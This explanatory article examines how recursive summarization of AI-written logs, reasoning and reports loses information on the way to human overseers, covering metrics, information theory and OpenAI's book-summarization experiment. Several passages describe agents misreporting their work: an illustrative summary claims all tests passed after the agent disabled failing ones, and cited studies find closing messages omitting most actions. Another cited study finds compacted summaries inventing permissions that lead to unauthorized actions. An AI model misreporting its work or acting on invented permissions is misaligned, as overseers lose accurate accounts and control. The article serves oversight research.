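# Recursive summarization between AI output and human readers: what each layer loses and how the loss is measured

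## How summaries come to stand between AI output and its readers

Recursive summarization shortens a long text for a reader who has little time or room for it. A language model summarizes the text piece by piece, a model then summarizes the combined summaries, and the process repeats until the result is short enough. Increasingly, the original text is also written by AI, such as code, logs of actions, research reports, and the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. AI systems produce so much of this text that the people responsible for it read summaries written by AI models instead.

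In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One researcher and several dozen AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using tools such as a command line) had produced it in 11 days. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, puts their output at roughly 6 billion tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, and the code at 13 million lines. A person reading one line a second without sleep would need about 150 days to get through the code. Nobody has to read it, because a program verifies every step of the proof, but most of what agents write has no such program to check it. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with 1,000 agents, it also used an automated monitor to check the agents' conduct by reviewing each action they took.

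Ordinary jobs also produce long logs. The log of a single long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), and most of it has no bearing on any given failure. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents. The developers found agent-written code hard to review and settled for "efficient, not perfect, oversight", for example by treating passed tests as a guarantee of correct code. Developers often read the message the agent writes when it finishes instead of the log. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such messages with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions and found that a message referred to about one action in eleven on average.

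Summarization is one proposed answer to the wider problem of scalable oversight, which is how to supervise work that is too long or too hard for a person to check directly. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried summarization on whole novels, with human judges who had not read the books.

### A long document, summarized in pieces

Suppose an AI system has written a 400-page audit of how a hospital handles its medicines, and the hospital's director has time to read only half a page.

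1. A program cuts the audit into 40 pieces of ten pages. A model reads each piece separately and writes half a page about it.
2. The program sorts the 40 summaries, 20 pages in all, into four groups. A model reads each group and writes half a page about it.
3. A model reads those four half-pages and writes the half-page that goes to the director.

Each of these steps is a layer, in which a model turns a text into a shorter one that the next reader, human or model, sees in its place. The source is the original text, in this case the audit. Summarizing pieces and then summarizing the joined summaries is called hierarchical merging. The main alternative is incremental updating, in which a model reads the pieces in order and rewrites one running summary after each. With 40 pieces, anything the model took from the first ten pages must survive 39 rewrites.

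Only the models in step 1 read any of the audit, and each reads a fortieth of it. Suppose page 170 records that the sample left out the night shifts. If the half-page summary of that piece omits this fact, the models in steps 2 and 3 have no sign that it is missing. If a summary contains a false sentence, the next model has nothing to compare it with and may well repeat it in smoother words. Contradictions are even harder to catch. If page 30 and page 310 give different figures for the same stock of morphine, no model in step 1 reads both pages, and the conflict can surface later only if the summaries include both figures.

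The director sees the last half-page and none of the 44 summaries beneath it, unless someone has stored them and gives her access. Storing them helps because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a person with the whole tree of summaries can trace an isolated fact back to the original text. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe a system at Anthropic that looks for misuse of its models. For a similar reason, they have the summarizing model cite examples that a reviewer can open. Both aids are better for catching false statements than omissions. The director can trace a suspicious sentence down the tree, but she has no sentence to trace for the night shifts because the half-page doesn't mention them.

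Sometimes no person reads even the final summary. An agent that works for hours fills up its input limit. A common remedy is context compaction, in which the agent summarizes its work so far, the software discards most of the history, and the agent continues from the summary. The summary's next reader is then a fresh run of the same model, which treats the text as its own notes.

### A model's reasoning, condensed for its user

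A shop owner asks a model which of two loans will cost her less. Before answering, the model works through the problem in 5,000 words of reasoning text, its full chain of thought. It adds up the interest on both loans, finds that the second contract gives no figure for the early-repayment fee, assumes 2 percent, and concludes that the second loan is cheaper. A separate model condenses this text into a 60-word reasoning summary, which states that the second loan has the lower total cost, fees included. The owner reads only the summary and the answer, neither of which mentions that the early-repayment fee is a guess.

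There is only one layer here, but the owner is worse off than the hospital director because she cannot ask for the source. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest American developers, both rule out access to the raw reasoning text in their guides for programmers, *Thinking* and *Reasoning models*. At Anthropic, the model that did the reasoning does not receive the summary, so it cannot correct it. Outside researchers face the same restriction. Only 670 of the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any record of the model's thinking. Those entries had a median length of 40 characters, which they take as a sign that the reasoning was summarized.

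### What a layer can get wrong

An omission is something the reader needed that is in a layer's input but missing from its output. The definition is limited to what the reader needed because every summary leaves something out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich use a broader definition for their figure of one action in eleven. They define omission as the share of logged actions that no claim in the agent's message refers to, so reading a file counts the same as deleting one. An average session had about 65 actions, and a developer could plausibly do without hearing about most of them. The figure is therefore a good measure of how much the messages compress the log, but weaker evidence that developers miss what they need.

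An unsupported claim is a statement in a summary that the source contradicts or does not contain. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, collected examples from agents that summarized their own work and continued from the summary. In one task, Ben Mehta approved renaming a file or record at step 1 and withdrew his approval at step 3, but the summary said he had approved it on one condition. False permissions were rare, appearing in at least 0.1 percent of the summaries by one small model and 1.3 percent of those by another, but they could lead to unauthorized actions. When Chu replaced the false sentences with neutral filler and reran the agents from the same point, unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. Chu chose that comparison after seeing the data, and a later set of runs showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs.

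Two scores measure these two kinds of error. Summary faithfulness is the share of a summary's claims that the source supports. Coverage is the share of the source's important content that the summary keeps. Because the first is a share of the summary and the second a share of the source, a summary can score very high on one and very low on the other.

Take an agent that has updated the payment software of an online shop, and a log that holds ten facts:

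1. The agent installed version 5 of the payment software.
2. It changed three files.
3. Of 40 tests, 38 passed.
4. The two that failed concern refunds.
5. The agent switched those two tests off.
6. It backed up the customer database before it began.
7. It deleted a folder of old logs.
8. It left a password readable in a settings file.
9. The work took 20 minutes.
10. The new version is live.

The shop's owner receives five sentences: "The agent installed version 5 of the payment software. It backed up the customer database first. It changed three files. All 40 tests passed. The new version is live."

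Four of the five sentences have support in the log, so faithfulness is 4/5, or 80 percent. If all ten facts count as important, the summary keeps four of them (1, 2, 6 and 10), so coverage is 4/10, or 40 percent. Deleting the false sentence about the tests raises faithfulness to 100 percent but leaves coverage at 40 percent, and the owner still does not know that refunds may be broken. Conversely, a text with all ten facts and ten invented ones has 100 percent coverage but 50 percent faithfulness.

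Coverage also depends on someone deciding beforehand which facts the reader needs. An owner who must decide tonight whether to keep the new version running needs only facts 3, 4, 5 and 8. The five sentences include none of these, so their coverage score is zero. Faithfulness is easier to compute because it needs no such list, but it counts every error equally. A wrong number of changed files would lower the summary's score as much as the false sentence about the tests.

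### Two gaps that share a name

"Faithfulness" has a second meaning in research on reasoning models. Summary faithfulness is how accurately a summary represents the text it condenses. Reasoning faithfulness, as *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) frames it, is whether a model's chain of thought reflects the internal process that produced its answer. *ReFIne* (2025) also requires the reasoning text to state every condition that influenced the solution, so a model can fall short just by omitting one.

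In the example of the two loans, the shop owner might also have mentioned that her brother-in-law works at the second bank. If that remark tipped the model towards the second loan but the reasoning text contained only arithmetic, a summary that reproduced the arithmetic perfectly would score 100 percent on both faithfulness and coverage, yet the owner would still not learn why she got that answer. A better summarizing model could not fix this, because it would read only the reasoning text, which doesn't mention the brother-in-law. With the guessed fee, by contrast, the reasoning text said the fee was a guess and the summary left that out.

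The two gaps need different tests. Anyone who has both texts can check a summary by comparing them, but checking reasoning text against the process behind it takes an experiment on the model, such as removing the remark about the brother-in-law and asking the question again. So a result about one gap is no evidence about the other, even though both affect a user who reads a reasoning summary.

### Ways of measuring the loss

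Researchers measure what a summary loses in four main ways:

- Human ratings: people read the source and the summary and grade the summary.
- Claim-by-claim checks: a person or a model splits the summary into single statements and looks for each one in the source.
- Questions answered from the summary alone: someone who has not seen the source, or a model, takes a test on its content.
- The success of readers who rely on it: people use the summary for a real decision, such as whether to accept an answer.

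Ratings can address both kinds of error. Sumers and colleagues had raters grade "accuracy" and "completeness" separately on a four-point scale. These correspond roughly to faithfulness and coverage, though they are grades rather than proportions. However, raters must read the source, which is the work the summary was meant to save people.

Checking a summary claim by claim directly measures its faithfulness, and also its coverage if someone first lists the important facts in the source. Researchers often have a model do the checking to save labour, but the model can be wrong. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked their model's verdicts by hand on 99 claims that simple text matching could not settle. The model had accepted 66 of these claims as supported by the log. They rejected 37 of those 66, and drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts on whether claims were true.

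Questions are good at exposing omissions, but only of material the questions cover. Wu and colleagues had a model answer an existing set of questions about books and film scripts from its summaries alone. A variant avoids having to choose questions by asking a model to reconstruct the whole source. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a model only the agent's closing message and asked which types of action the agent had taken, and it recovered roughly a fifth of the log.

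Readers' success is the most direct measure of whether a summary serves its purpose, but it is also the slowest to measure, and it reflects readers' habits as well as the quality of the text. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) includes reasoning condensed to under 250 words in its user study materials. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent's work. A redesigned display helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on how often they were right.

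## What information theory predicts about stacked summaries

Information theory measures how much one message reveals about another, and it sets limits on any chain of summaries, whichever models write them. The central result is the data-processing inequality. Suppose that one model makes a summary S₁ from the source X, a second model makes S₂ from S₁ alone, and a third makes S₃ from S₂ alone. Then

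I(X; S₃) ≤ I(X; S₂) ≤ I(X; S₁)

The mutual information I(X; S) between a source X and a summary S is the amount, usually counted in bits, by which reading S reduces a reader's uncertainty about X. No later layer can hold more information about the source than an earlier one. In the hospital audit, S₁ is all 40 half-page summaries together, S₂ is the four summaries that follow, and S₃ is the half-page on the director's desk.

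Two audits might match word for word, except that in one of them the sample left out the night shifts. If the first 40 summaries are the same for both, the director cannot tell from anything a later model writes which audit she has. *KVMEM* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to context compaction. When two different work histories shrink to the same summary, an agent that has only the summary cannot answer a question that depends on the difference.

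For incremental updating, the limit applies only to older material, because each update adds a new piece of the document and can increase the summary's information about the whole. *ConCise* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows that information about the facts from round k can only stay level or fall as the model rewrites the summary in later rounds, assuming that no later round retrieves the same facts again. A novel that repeats its hero's name on every page violates this assumption, but the repetition doesn't harm the summary.

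The inequality gives no figure for the loss. A layer that copied every needed fact would satisfy it too.

### Ways around the limit

The inequality holds only if each summary is made from the previous one alone. A system can break that condition by letting a later step reopen the source. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, tested this with a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which read a long document in chunks with twelve facts spread through it. In one version, the model repeatedly overwrote its notes with a fresh summary. In the other, the software archived every chunk and fetched the relevant ones for each question. Recall stayed near 0.95 with the archive and was between 0.33 and 0.56 with repeated summaries. Because the archive held the whole document, the test compares access to the source with no access. A stronger summarizer might well have kept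 more than half of the twelve facts.

Reopening the source helps only if the search finds the right passage and the passage fits. *H-Mem+* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for long conversations that searches both the summaries and the original turns. The researchers point out that adding the originals makes facts available but doesn't guarantee that the memory will return them, because extra candidates can push useful ones out of the limited space.

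A summarizing model also breaks the condition by drawing on what it learned in training. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) accounts for this by treating background knowledge B as an input alongside the data D. The output Y can then hold no more information about an unknown M than the two inputs hold together: I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D, B). Colaco and Lahjouji infer from this that a summary can omit facts already stored in the model's weights.

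A model can use background knowledge to restore a lost fact or invent one. Suppose an early summary of the audit names the drug warfarin but drops the remark that it thins the blood. A later model can correctly restore that remark. If the summary also drops the sentence about the night shifts, the later model can write just as fluently, but wrongly, that the sample covered all shifts, because samples in such reports often do. The director cannot tell the two additions apart. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) makes the general point that a later step can generate new information, but not information about the earlier message.

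Training can encourage such inventions. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, a method for training a model to keep a running summary, argue that a model rewarded only for helping with later questions can fill spare room with plausible text without lowering its score. They added a reward for staying close to the input. In simulated conversations, this cut the share of claims that contradicted the source from 6.5 to 4.3 percent. On scientific papers, the share was slightly higher with the extra reward, at 1.1 percent compared with 0.6 percent without it. The argument therefore fits the conversations, where the model had to infer a user's unstated wishes, better than the papers, where the facts were in the text.

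### How losses compound

Suppose each layer keeps a needed detail with probability 0.9 and states a kept detail correctly with probability 0.97, and that layers fail independently. One layer then delivers the detail intact with probability 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.873, and three layers do so with probability 0.873³, or about 0.67.

Omissions account for most of that loss. After three layers, the director's half-page would be missing 27 percent of the details she needed, and about 9 percent of the details that remain would be wrong (1 − 0.97³).

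These probabilities are only illustrative, and the assumption that all details are alike is surely false. Suppose instead that half of the details survive every layer and the other half survive each layer with probability 0.8. The average for one layer is still 0.9, but the chain behaves differently:

| Layers | All details at 0.9 | Half at 1, half at 0.8 | The fragile half alone |
|---|---|---|---|
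| 1 | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 75.6% | 51.2% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 55.4% | 10.7% |

The average loss slows down because the fragile details run out. Nine in ten of them are gone by the time the average levels off at about half, so someone who tracked only the average might wrongly conclude that the later layers do little damage.

Real chains probably resemble the mixed case. A detail that survives the first layer is likely to be of a kind that summarizing models tend to keep, so it has a better chance of surviving the second. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) lists details that summaries tend to omit but that are often needed to answer later questions: exact values, rejected options, negation, units and timestamps. Yan and colleagues found that numbers, timestamps and lists degraded more easily than other content. The facts that the owner of the online shop needed,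 such as 38 of 40 tests passing, are of this kind.

Colaco and Lahjouji predicted that an agent's errors would grow faster than linearly with the number of compactions, whereas in the compounding model each layer loses a share of the smaller amount left by the layer before. The test gives their prediction little support. Recall was lowest when the model compacted most often, but the summaries had lost roughly half the facts even at the lower frequencies.

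Jeong and colleagues prove that if each update to a running summary loses at most ε bits of the information that the task requires, then t updates lose at most t × ε bits. The bound holds only if, among other things, the summarizer has no advance access to the answers. It describes the worst case, and a summary with enough room for everything the task needs can in principle lose nothing.

### A merging tree against a running summary

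If a source is split into 200 pieces, a model using incremental updating summarizes the first piece and then rewrites that summary 199 times, once for each later piece. A merging tree with groups of ten reduces 200 summaries to 20, then 2, then 1, so the model rewrites the first piece's content three times. With groups of five, it rewrites that content four times. Doubling the source to 400 pieces adds 200 rewrites under incremental updating but none in the tree with groups of ten.

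Under the compounding model, a detail that survives each rewrite with probability 0.99 has a 97 percent chance of surviving a tree's three rewrites and a 13.5 percent chance of surviving a running summary's 199. If each merge in the tree keeps a detail with probability 0.9, the running summary would have to keep it with probability 0.9984 at every update to do as well.

However, the number of rewrites overstates the tree's advantage, because a merge is harder than an update. Merging in groups of ten means fitting ten summaries into the length of one. An update adds only one new piece and can leave the old sentences unchanged, but once the summary is full, the model must either leave out new material or drop old material.

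Jeong and colleagues measured how much information survives repeated summarization. Their models read scientific papers in up to 25 chunks of about 500 tokens, keeping a running summary of at most 500 tokens. A separate model then answered multiple-choice questions from the final summary, losing points for wrong answers so that random guessing would score zero on average. On questions about chunks 3 to 7, whose content had to survive 13 to 22 further updates, a model with no special training scored 17 percent and one trained with MaxIM scored 49 percent. On separate questions that drew on several sections of a paper, the scores were 31 and 66 percent. Training more than doubled the score on both sets, but because the questions differ, comparing the two sets doesn't cleanly measure how much information is lost through the extra updates.

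Planning ahead was an important part of that training, because a summary that makes the best use of chunk 1 can leave too little room for chunk 20. A model trained instead on whichever of eight candidate summaries looked best at each step scored 29 percent on the broader questions, slightly below the untrained model.

A system can also add to its summary instead of rewriting it. In Yan and colleagues' system, the model adds a short conclusion after each search round and leaves the earlier ones unchanged, so no recorded information is lost. But the notes grow with every round, and mistakes are kept too. In one case, the question was which of two film directors died first. The model's first-round conclusion was that this could not be determined. That note carried forward word for word, and the final answer was wrong even though later rounds brought new evidence. In twelve comparisons with systems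 that kept the full history, accuracy rose in five and fell or stayed level in seven, while the input in the fourth round shrank by 65 percent on average. Yan and colleagues did not test a version that rewrites its summary, so the advantage over rewriting remains theoretical.

### Length against loss

Every summary trades length against loss. Information theorists call the length the rate and the loss the distortion, and a rate-distortion curve gives the smallest loss achievable at each length. Researchers can measure loss in different ways. *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (Gong, Sur and colleagues, 2026), a study from SRI International, counts the questions about a source that a summary leaves unanswered.

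That choice lets them calculate an ideal curve. Each question depends on one statement, and the rate is the number of words in that statement. If four statements take 5, 8, 12 and 25 words, the shortest summary that answers one question has 5 words, and those that answer two, three and four have 13, 25 and 50. Each further answer takes more words than the last. The calculation weights all questions at the same level of detail equally, so the ideal summary includes the shortest statements first, whether or not they matter most to the reader.

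In the experiment, GPT-5.2 broke down passages of about 5,000 tokens into statements, from main points to details, and wrote questions on them. Various models then summarized the passages at increasing lengths, and GPT-4.1-mini answered the questions from each summary alone. Error generally fell faster with length for larger models. For two small models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-4.1-mini, it fell about as fast as for the larger ones below about 300 words, but fell little beyond about 500.

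On some curves, longer summaries led to more wrong answers. Gong and colleagues suggest that inconsistent or invented sentences caused these extra errors, but they did not test this. The answering model's own mistakes also count as loss in every curve. Each summary was written directly from the passage, so the curves describe a single layer. The "hierarchical" in the title refers to the questions.

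Jeong and colleagues report a comparable curve for a running summary, again on the broader questions. Their trained model scored 34 percent with 100 tokens and 66 percent with 500, then levelled off at about 67 percent. The untrained model needed 2,000 tokens to reach 64 percent. At a fixed length, the loss depends heavily on what the summarizer keeps.

A summary's length alone sets a minimum error rate. Colaco and Lahjouji derive one from Fano's inequality, a standard result that links missing information to wrong answers. If an answer contains H bits that the question does not give away, and the summary has room for only B bits, the probability of error is at least (H − B − 1) divided by the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers. For example, an agent that must recall a random 64-bit key from a summary with room for only 20 bits will be wrong at least (64 − 20 − 1)/64, or 67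 percent, of the time.

For ordinary questions, this lower bound on loss is far below the losses researchers observe. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 500-token summary can in principle carry about 8,300 bits, while the answers to five four-option questions take up only 10 bits. Summarizing is difficult because the summarizer must choose what to keep without seeing the questions that determine which 10 bits are needed.

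### What the formal work on compaction proves

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, model a condenser that reads an agent's history and writes a message of at most B bits without knowing what question will follow. An interpreter then answers the question from the message alone. Their main theorem is that the smallest B that keeps the error below a chosen level equals the one-way communication complexity of the same task. This is the length of the shortest message a sender who knows the history can write to let a receiver who knows only the question answer it within the same error limit. The proof is short because the condenser corresponds to the sender and the interpreter to the receiver. Decades of known limits on communication therefore apply to compaction.

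In one of their examples, an agent has recorded which outside software packages a project uses. Later the user asks whether any of those packages appears on a list of packages with known security flaws. Since the list could name any package, the summary must identify exactly which packages the project uses. For 200 packages out of about a million, that takes at least 2,470 bits. A plain list of 20-bit identifiers takes 4,000 bits, so even the most compact encoding would save less than half.

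Tirmazi and colleagues also compare free-form summaries with methods that only select which items to keep. They construct a task with n possible items in which free-form text needs n bits and selection needs n × log₂ n. For 1,024 items, free-form text needs 1,024 bits and selection needs 10,240. The free-form figure assumes the best possible text, which a language model may not find.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

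- The agent compacts its history once. The researchers leave repeated compaction as an open problem, though they note that a single compaction is the most favourable case, because later ones work on its output.
- The condenser does not see the question, and whoever picks the question does not see the summary.
- The limits concern information and ignore computation. A lower limit binds every model, but a length that suffices in principle may be out of reach for an actual summarizer.

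To compare a deployed system with the theoretical optimum, the researchers gave Anthropic's compaction service, running Claude Opus 4.8, a list of 15,000 web addresses. They told the model that it would later be asked only whether a given address was on the list. After compaction, it answered 50 to 56 percent of these questions wrongly across three runs, no better than guessing. With the full list in its context, it answered 2 percent wrongly. The summaries described general features of the list, such as its many fake PayPal pages and its links about Montreal and hockey.

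A Bloom filter, a compact data structure designed for this kind of lookup, would have gotten about a third of the questions wrong if it were the same size as the summaries. Even the best possible method would have gotten about a quarter wrong, because the summaries totaled about 14,000 bits, less than one bit per address. So the model failed partly because it wrote so little. Few users need to look up arbitrary entries in a list of 15,000, but the test shows that a summary can keep the gist of a text while losing almost all of its individual items.

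Zeng and colleagues prove a retention theorem for a tree of summaries, but they caution that it measures how precisely each layer locates an episode in the index and does not bound the meaning that the summaries preserve. If all units in the lower layer are equally likely, the share of information that passes to the layer above is at most log N₁ / log N₂, where N₁ is the number of units in the upper layer and N₂ the number in the lower. For 1,000 episodes in 100 groups, the limit is two-thirds, because knowing the group supplies two of the three digits needed to identify the episode. The limit would be the same if every summary were blank. Zeng and colleagues add that the data-processing inequality covers the text of the summaries only if each summary derives from the one below. A system that writes each level with a separate prompt from the original conversation does not meet that condition.

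## A training experiment in summarizing whole books with human feedback

Information theory limits what a chain of summaries can carry, but how much a real chain loses depends on the models in it and their training. Recursive summarization as a way of supervising AI began with a 2021 experiment in which Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained such a chain on novels. Earlier systems had summarized long documents in two stages, while the OpenAI team repeated one trained step until a whole novel was down to a few hundred words.

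OpenAI's announcement, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), presents the work as a test of scalable oversight. Novels suited the purpose because judging a summary properly requires reading the book, which took the labelers, who were paid to write and judge summaries, more than 12 hours on average. The team wanted to know whether labelers could train a good summarizer without reading the whole book.

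### A book as a tree of small tasks

The idea came from two 2018 proposals. In iterated amplification, by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, a person answers a hard question with help from copies of a model that each answer an easier part. The model then trains on the combined answers, which makes it a better helper for harder questions. Christiano and colleagues had tried this only on simple algorithmic problems. In recursive reward modeling, by Leike and colleagues, models trained on simpler tasks help a person judge answers to a harder one, and those judgments train the next model. In the book experiment, the help was model-written summaries of short passages. Labelers read these instead of the passages when they judged the summary of a longer stretch.

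Wu and colleagues divided texts by a fixed rule, although the general scheme allows the model to decide how to divide a task. If a text is too long to summarize directly, a program cuts it into pieces of similar length, and the model works through them by hierarchical merging. The program cuts at chapter breaks and other white space where possible, and a random number shifts the exact positions. Shifting the cuts noticeably changed the final summaries, so what a reader learned about a book depended partly on where the program divided it.

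A passage from the middle of a novel often makes little sense alone, so the model also received its summaries of the preceding text from the same level of the tree, as many as fit in its input limit of 2,048 tokens. When it summarized pages 5 and 6, for instance, it had those pages in full and the end of its summaries of pages 1 to 4. The team also tried supplying the preceding text itself, but this worked less well because so little of it fit. Because the model uses its earlier summaries as context, a mistake about page 3 can affect the summary of page 5 as well as the summaries higher up.

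An average book produced about 200 pieces of roughly 600 tokens each. The model merged the first summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and later ones in groups of up to eight. The team capped the length of each summary, and the caps give the largest possible size of each layer's output:

| Text | Number | Tokens each, at most | Total tokens | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The book, in pieces | 200 | about 600 | 120,000 | |
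| First layer | 200 | 128 | 25,600 | 4.7 to 1 |
| Second layer | 20 | 192 | 3,840 | 6.7 to 1 |
| Third layer | 3 | 384 | 1,152 | 3.3 to 1 |
| Final summary | 1 | 384 | 384 | 3 to 1 |

Overall, the text shrinks by roughly 300 to 1. The actual reduction was often greater, because summaries in the top two layers were usually closer to 192 tokens than to 384. A 192-token final summary would be a reduction of more than 600 to 1.

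Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* gives measured word counts for *Romeo and Juliet*, a much shorter text. The first layer reduced the play's 25,433 words to 72 summaries totaling 5,809 words, the second reduced those to seven summaries totaling 692 words, and the third produced a single summary of 116 words. The overall reduction is about 220 to 1. The first layer's reduction, 4.4 to 1, is close to the 4.7 to 1 in the table.

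### Training the summarizer

The team started from GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, in versions with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Training had four steps, and the team repeated the last three with newer versions of the model:

1. Labelers wrote summaries themselves, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. The model wrote two summaries of the same text, and a labeler chose the better one.
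3. The team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which summary a labeler would choose.
4. The summarizer wrote many more summaries and adjusted itself to score higher with the reward model. This is reinforcement learning. A penalty kept the summarizer from drifting too far from the version that imitated people.

Under the guidelines, labelers judged summaries on coverage, accuracy and coherence. Higher in the tree, they also looked for abstraction, meaning larger themes instead of a list of events. They judged each summary relative to its length. Otherwise the model might have learned to write the longest summary the cap allowed.

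Choosing between summaries was much faster than writing one. For a single piece of a book, labelers needed about 2.5 minutes to read the text and 4 minutes to write a summary. When they made three comparisons after one reading, each comparison took about 1.8 minutes, including its share of the reading time. Comparisons were also more useful than additional written summaries once the model was reasonably good. In a test on single pieces with the smaller model, 10,000 written summaries plus 10,000 comparisons gave clearly better results than 20,000 written summaries.

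The order of training mattered because each layer's input is the output of the layer below. If the first summaries are poor, labelers waste their time judging second-layer summaries built from them. And when the model improves at the bottom layer, the upper layers receive text different from what they trained on. The team therefore began with the opening 10 to 13 pieces of each book, added the summary that merges them once those looked reasonable, and moved to the whole tree last. They judged by eye when to move on. A single model for all layers worked better than separate ones.

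Reading and summarizing a whole book took a labeler more than 50 times as long as one of these small tasks. In the time they took to produce about 100,000 summaries and comparisons, the labelers could have read and summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

### How good the book summaries were

For the final test, the team used the 40 most popular books published in 2020, according to Goodreads. These were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book and wrote their own summaries, then rated each other's and the models' from 1 to 7. When they compared two model summaries of the same book, they agreed on which was better nearly 80 percent of the time.

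Over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average human-written summary, and over 15 percent scored 5. On average, however, the model's summaries scored well below the human ones. The large model did significantly better when trained with reinforcement learning than when trained only to imitate labelers.

Summaries with high scores could still contain factual errors. A summary of *Dear Edward*, a novel about a boy who is the only survivor of a plane crash, scored 6 overall and 6 for accuracy. The model wrote that a man named Mark sent the boy a letter about money he had left him in his will. According to a labeler's summary, Mark was a passenger on the plane, and Mark's brother gave the boy the money. An overall grade may not reflect a mistake like this, which is one reason later researchers checked book summaries claim by claim.

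Model summaries of nonfiction got higher ratings than those of fiction. The six nonfiction books among the 40 ranked first, second, fourth, fifth, seventh and eleventh by average rating. Six books is a small sample, but the labelers' comments supported the same conclusion. The audits and logs that AI systems write are more like those six books than like the novels, so the ratings for novels may understate how well models can summarize such documents.

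Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single step of the tree. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from layer to layer. The two sets of scores are not fully comparable, though. Raters of the whole-book summaries had read the book, but raters of a single step had read only the model's input for that step, so they could not detect some errors that a reader of the book would notice.

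### What the last layer lost

A tree of summaries allows a more direct measurement because it contains the same book at two neighboring lengths, as the joined summaries just below the top and as the final summary the model made from them. The team had a separate question-answering model with 3 billion parameters use each text to answer questions from NarrativeQA, a collection of questions about books and film scripts.

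ROUGE-L and METEOR score the answers by comparing them with reference answers. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both answers, allowing gaps, and measures how much of the two answers that sequence covers. If the reference is "she drowns in the lake", the answer "she dies in the lake" has four of the five words in order and scores 80 out of 100. The wrong answer "she drowns in the river" also scores 80. METEOR matches individual words, counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches, and deducts points when the matched words are in a different order. It penalizes missing words more than extra ones.

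The answers scored 21.0 on ROUGE-L and 10.5 on METEOR with the joined summaries, and 18.5 and 9.0 with the final summary. The last layer therefore lowered the ROUGE-L score by about 12 percent and the METEOR score by about 14 percent.

These percentages probably understate the loss of useful information. A model can score some points by guessing without a summary, so the summaries contributed less than the full 21.0 points, and the missing 2.5 are a larger share of that contribution. However, the measured loss combines the effects of rewriting the text again and shortening it. In a different collection of books, the joined summaries averaged 719 tokens, while a final summary could have at most 384. Separating these effects would require a summary of the same length written directly from the book, which was impossible with an input limit of 2,048 tokens.

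The scores were also low in absolute terms. An earlier system that searched the full text for relevant passages had reached 32.0 on ROUGE-L, and OpenAI amended its claim about the benchmark after learning of better prior results. The team also found that this kind of test can mislead, because the largest GPT-3 answered the questions extremely well without a summary, apparently because it had memorized the books.

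A smaller experiment examined how much a summarizer loses by not knowing what the reader will ask. The team reran the summarization tree with a question added to the instructions at every step, so that the model either answered it or kept whatever was relevant. They checked the final summaries by hand and found that these contained the answer to 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. Another 8 answers were partly present or could be inferred in the summaries written with the question, and 12 in the ordinary ones.

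Nearly three times as many answers reached the top of the tree when the model was given the question at every layer. Most still did not, but some of these failures had nothing to do with summarizing, because a substantial share of the questions appeared to be paired with the wrong book. The method also requires another pass through the whole tree for every new question, and a reader who doesn't yet know what to ask cannot use it.

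### How the summaries went wrong

Some errors came from reading a passage in isolation. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants to dance, but the model had only part of the chapter and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". The model introduced this unsupported claim in the first layer, while working directly from the original text.

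Other losses were harder to assign to any one step. In a mystery, a detail from chapter 2 may become important only in the last chapter. A growing resentment between two characters may consist of thirty small moments, none important enough to include in its chapter's summary. Every first-layer summary can be a fair account of its piece, and the final summary can still miss the point of the book. Supplying earlier summaries as context doesn't solve this, because they contain nothing about later chapters and already omit the small moments.

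Labelers complained most often that the model confused characters. *In an Instant* is a novel about a girl named Finn who dies in a crash and watches over her family and her best friend, Mo. In one summary, which scored 2, Mo died in the crash and Vance was the brother of Oz, who is Finn's brother in the novel. Wu and colleagues suspect that pronouns, long dialogues and the joining of separate summaries made such mix-ups worse. Labelers also found that the model gave too much space to the early parts of a book and often listed events without showing how they were connected. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention his presidency.

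The model also drew on what it had learned before the project. To test this, the team replaced many of the characters' names in *Harry Potter* and had the model summarize the altered text. The model changed "you-know-who" to Voldemort, even though the altered text gave that character a different name. Its summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games* included characters from the original trilogy who do not appear in the prequel. These details might make either summary more convincing to a reader who knew the series.

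Training on the full tree brought no gain, which is the most awkward result for the method. A model trained only on the first two layers of each book's opening section did about as well on whole books as one trained on every layer. The last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, so the team used the earlier model for their other results.

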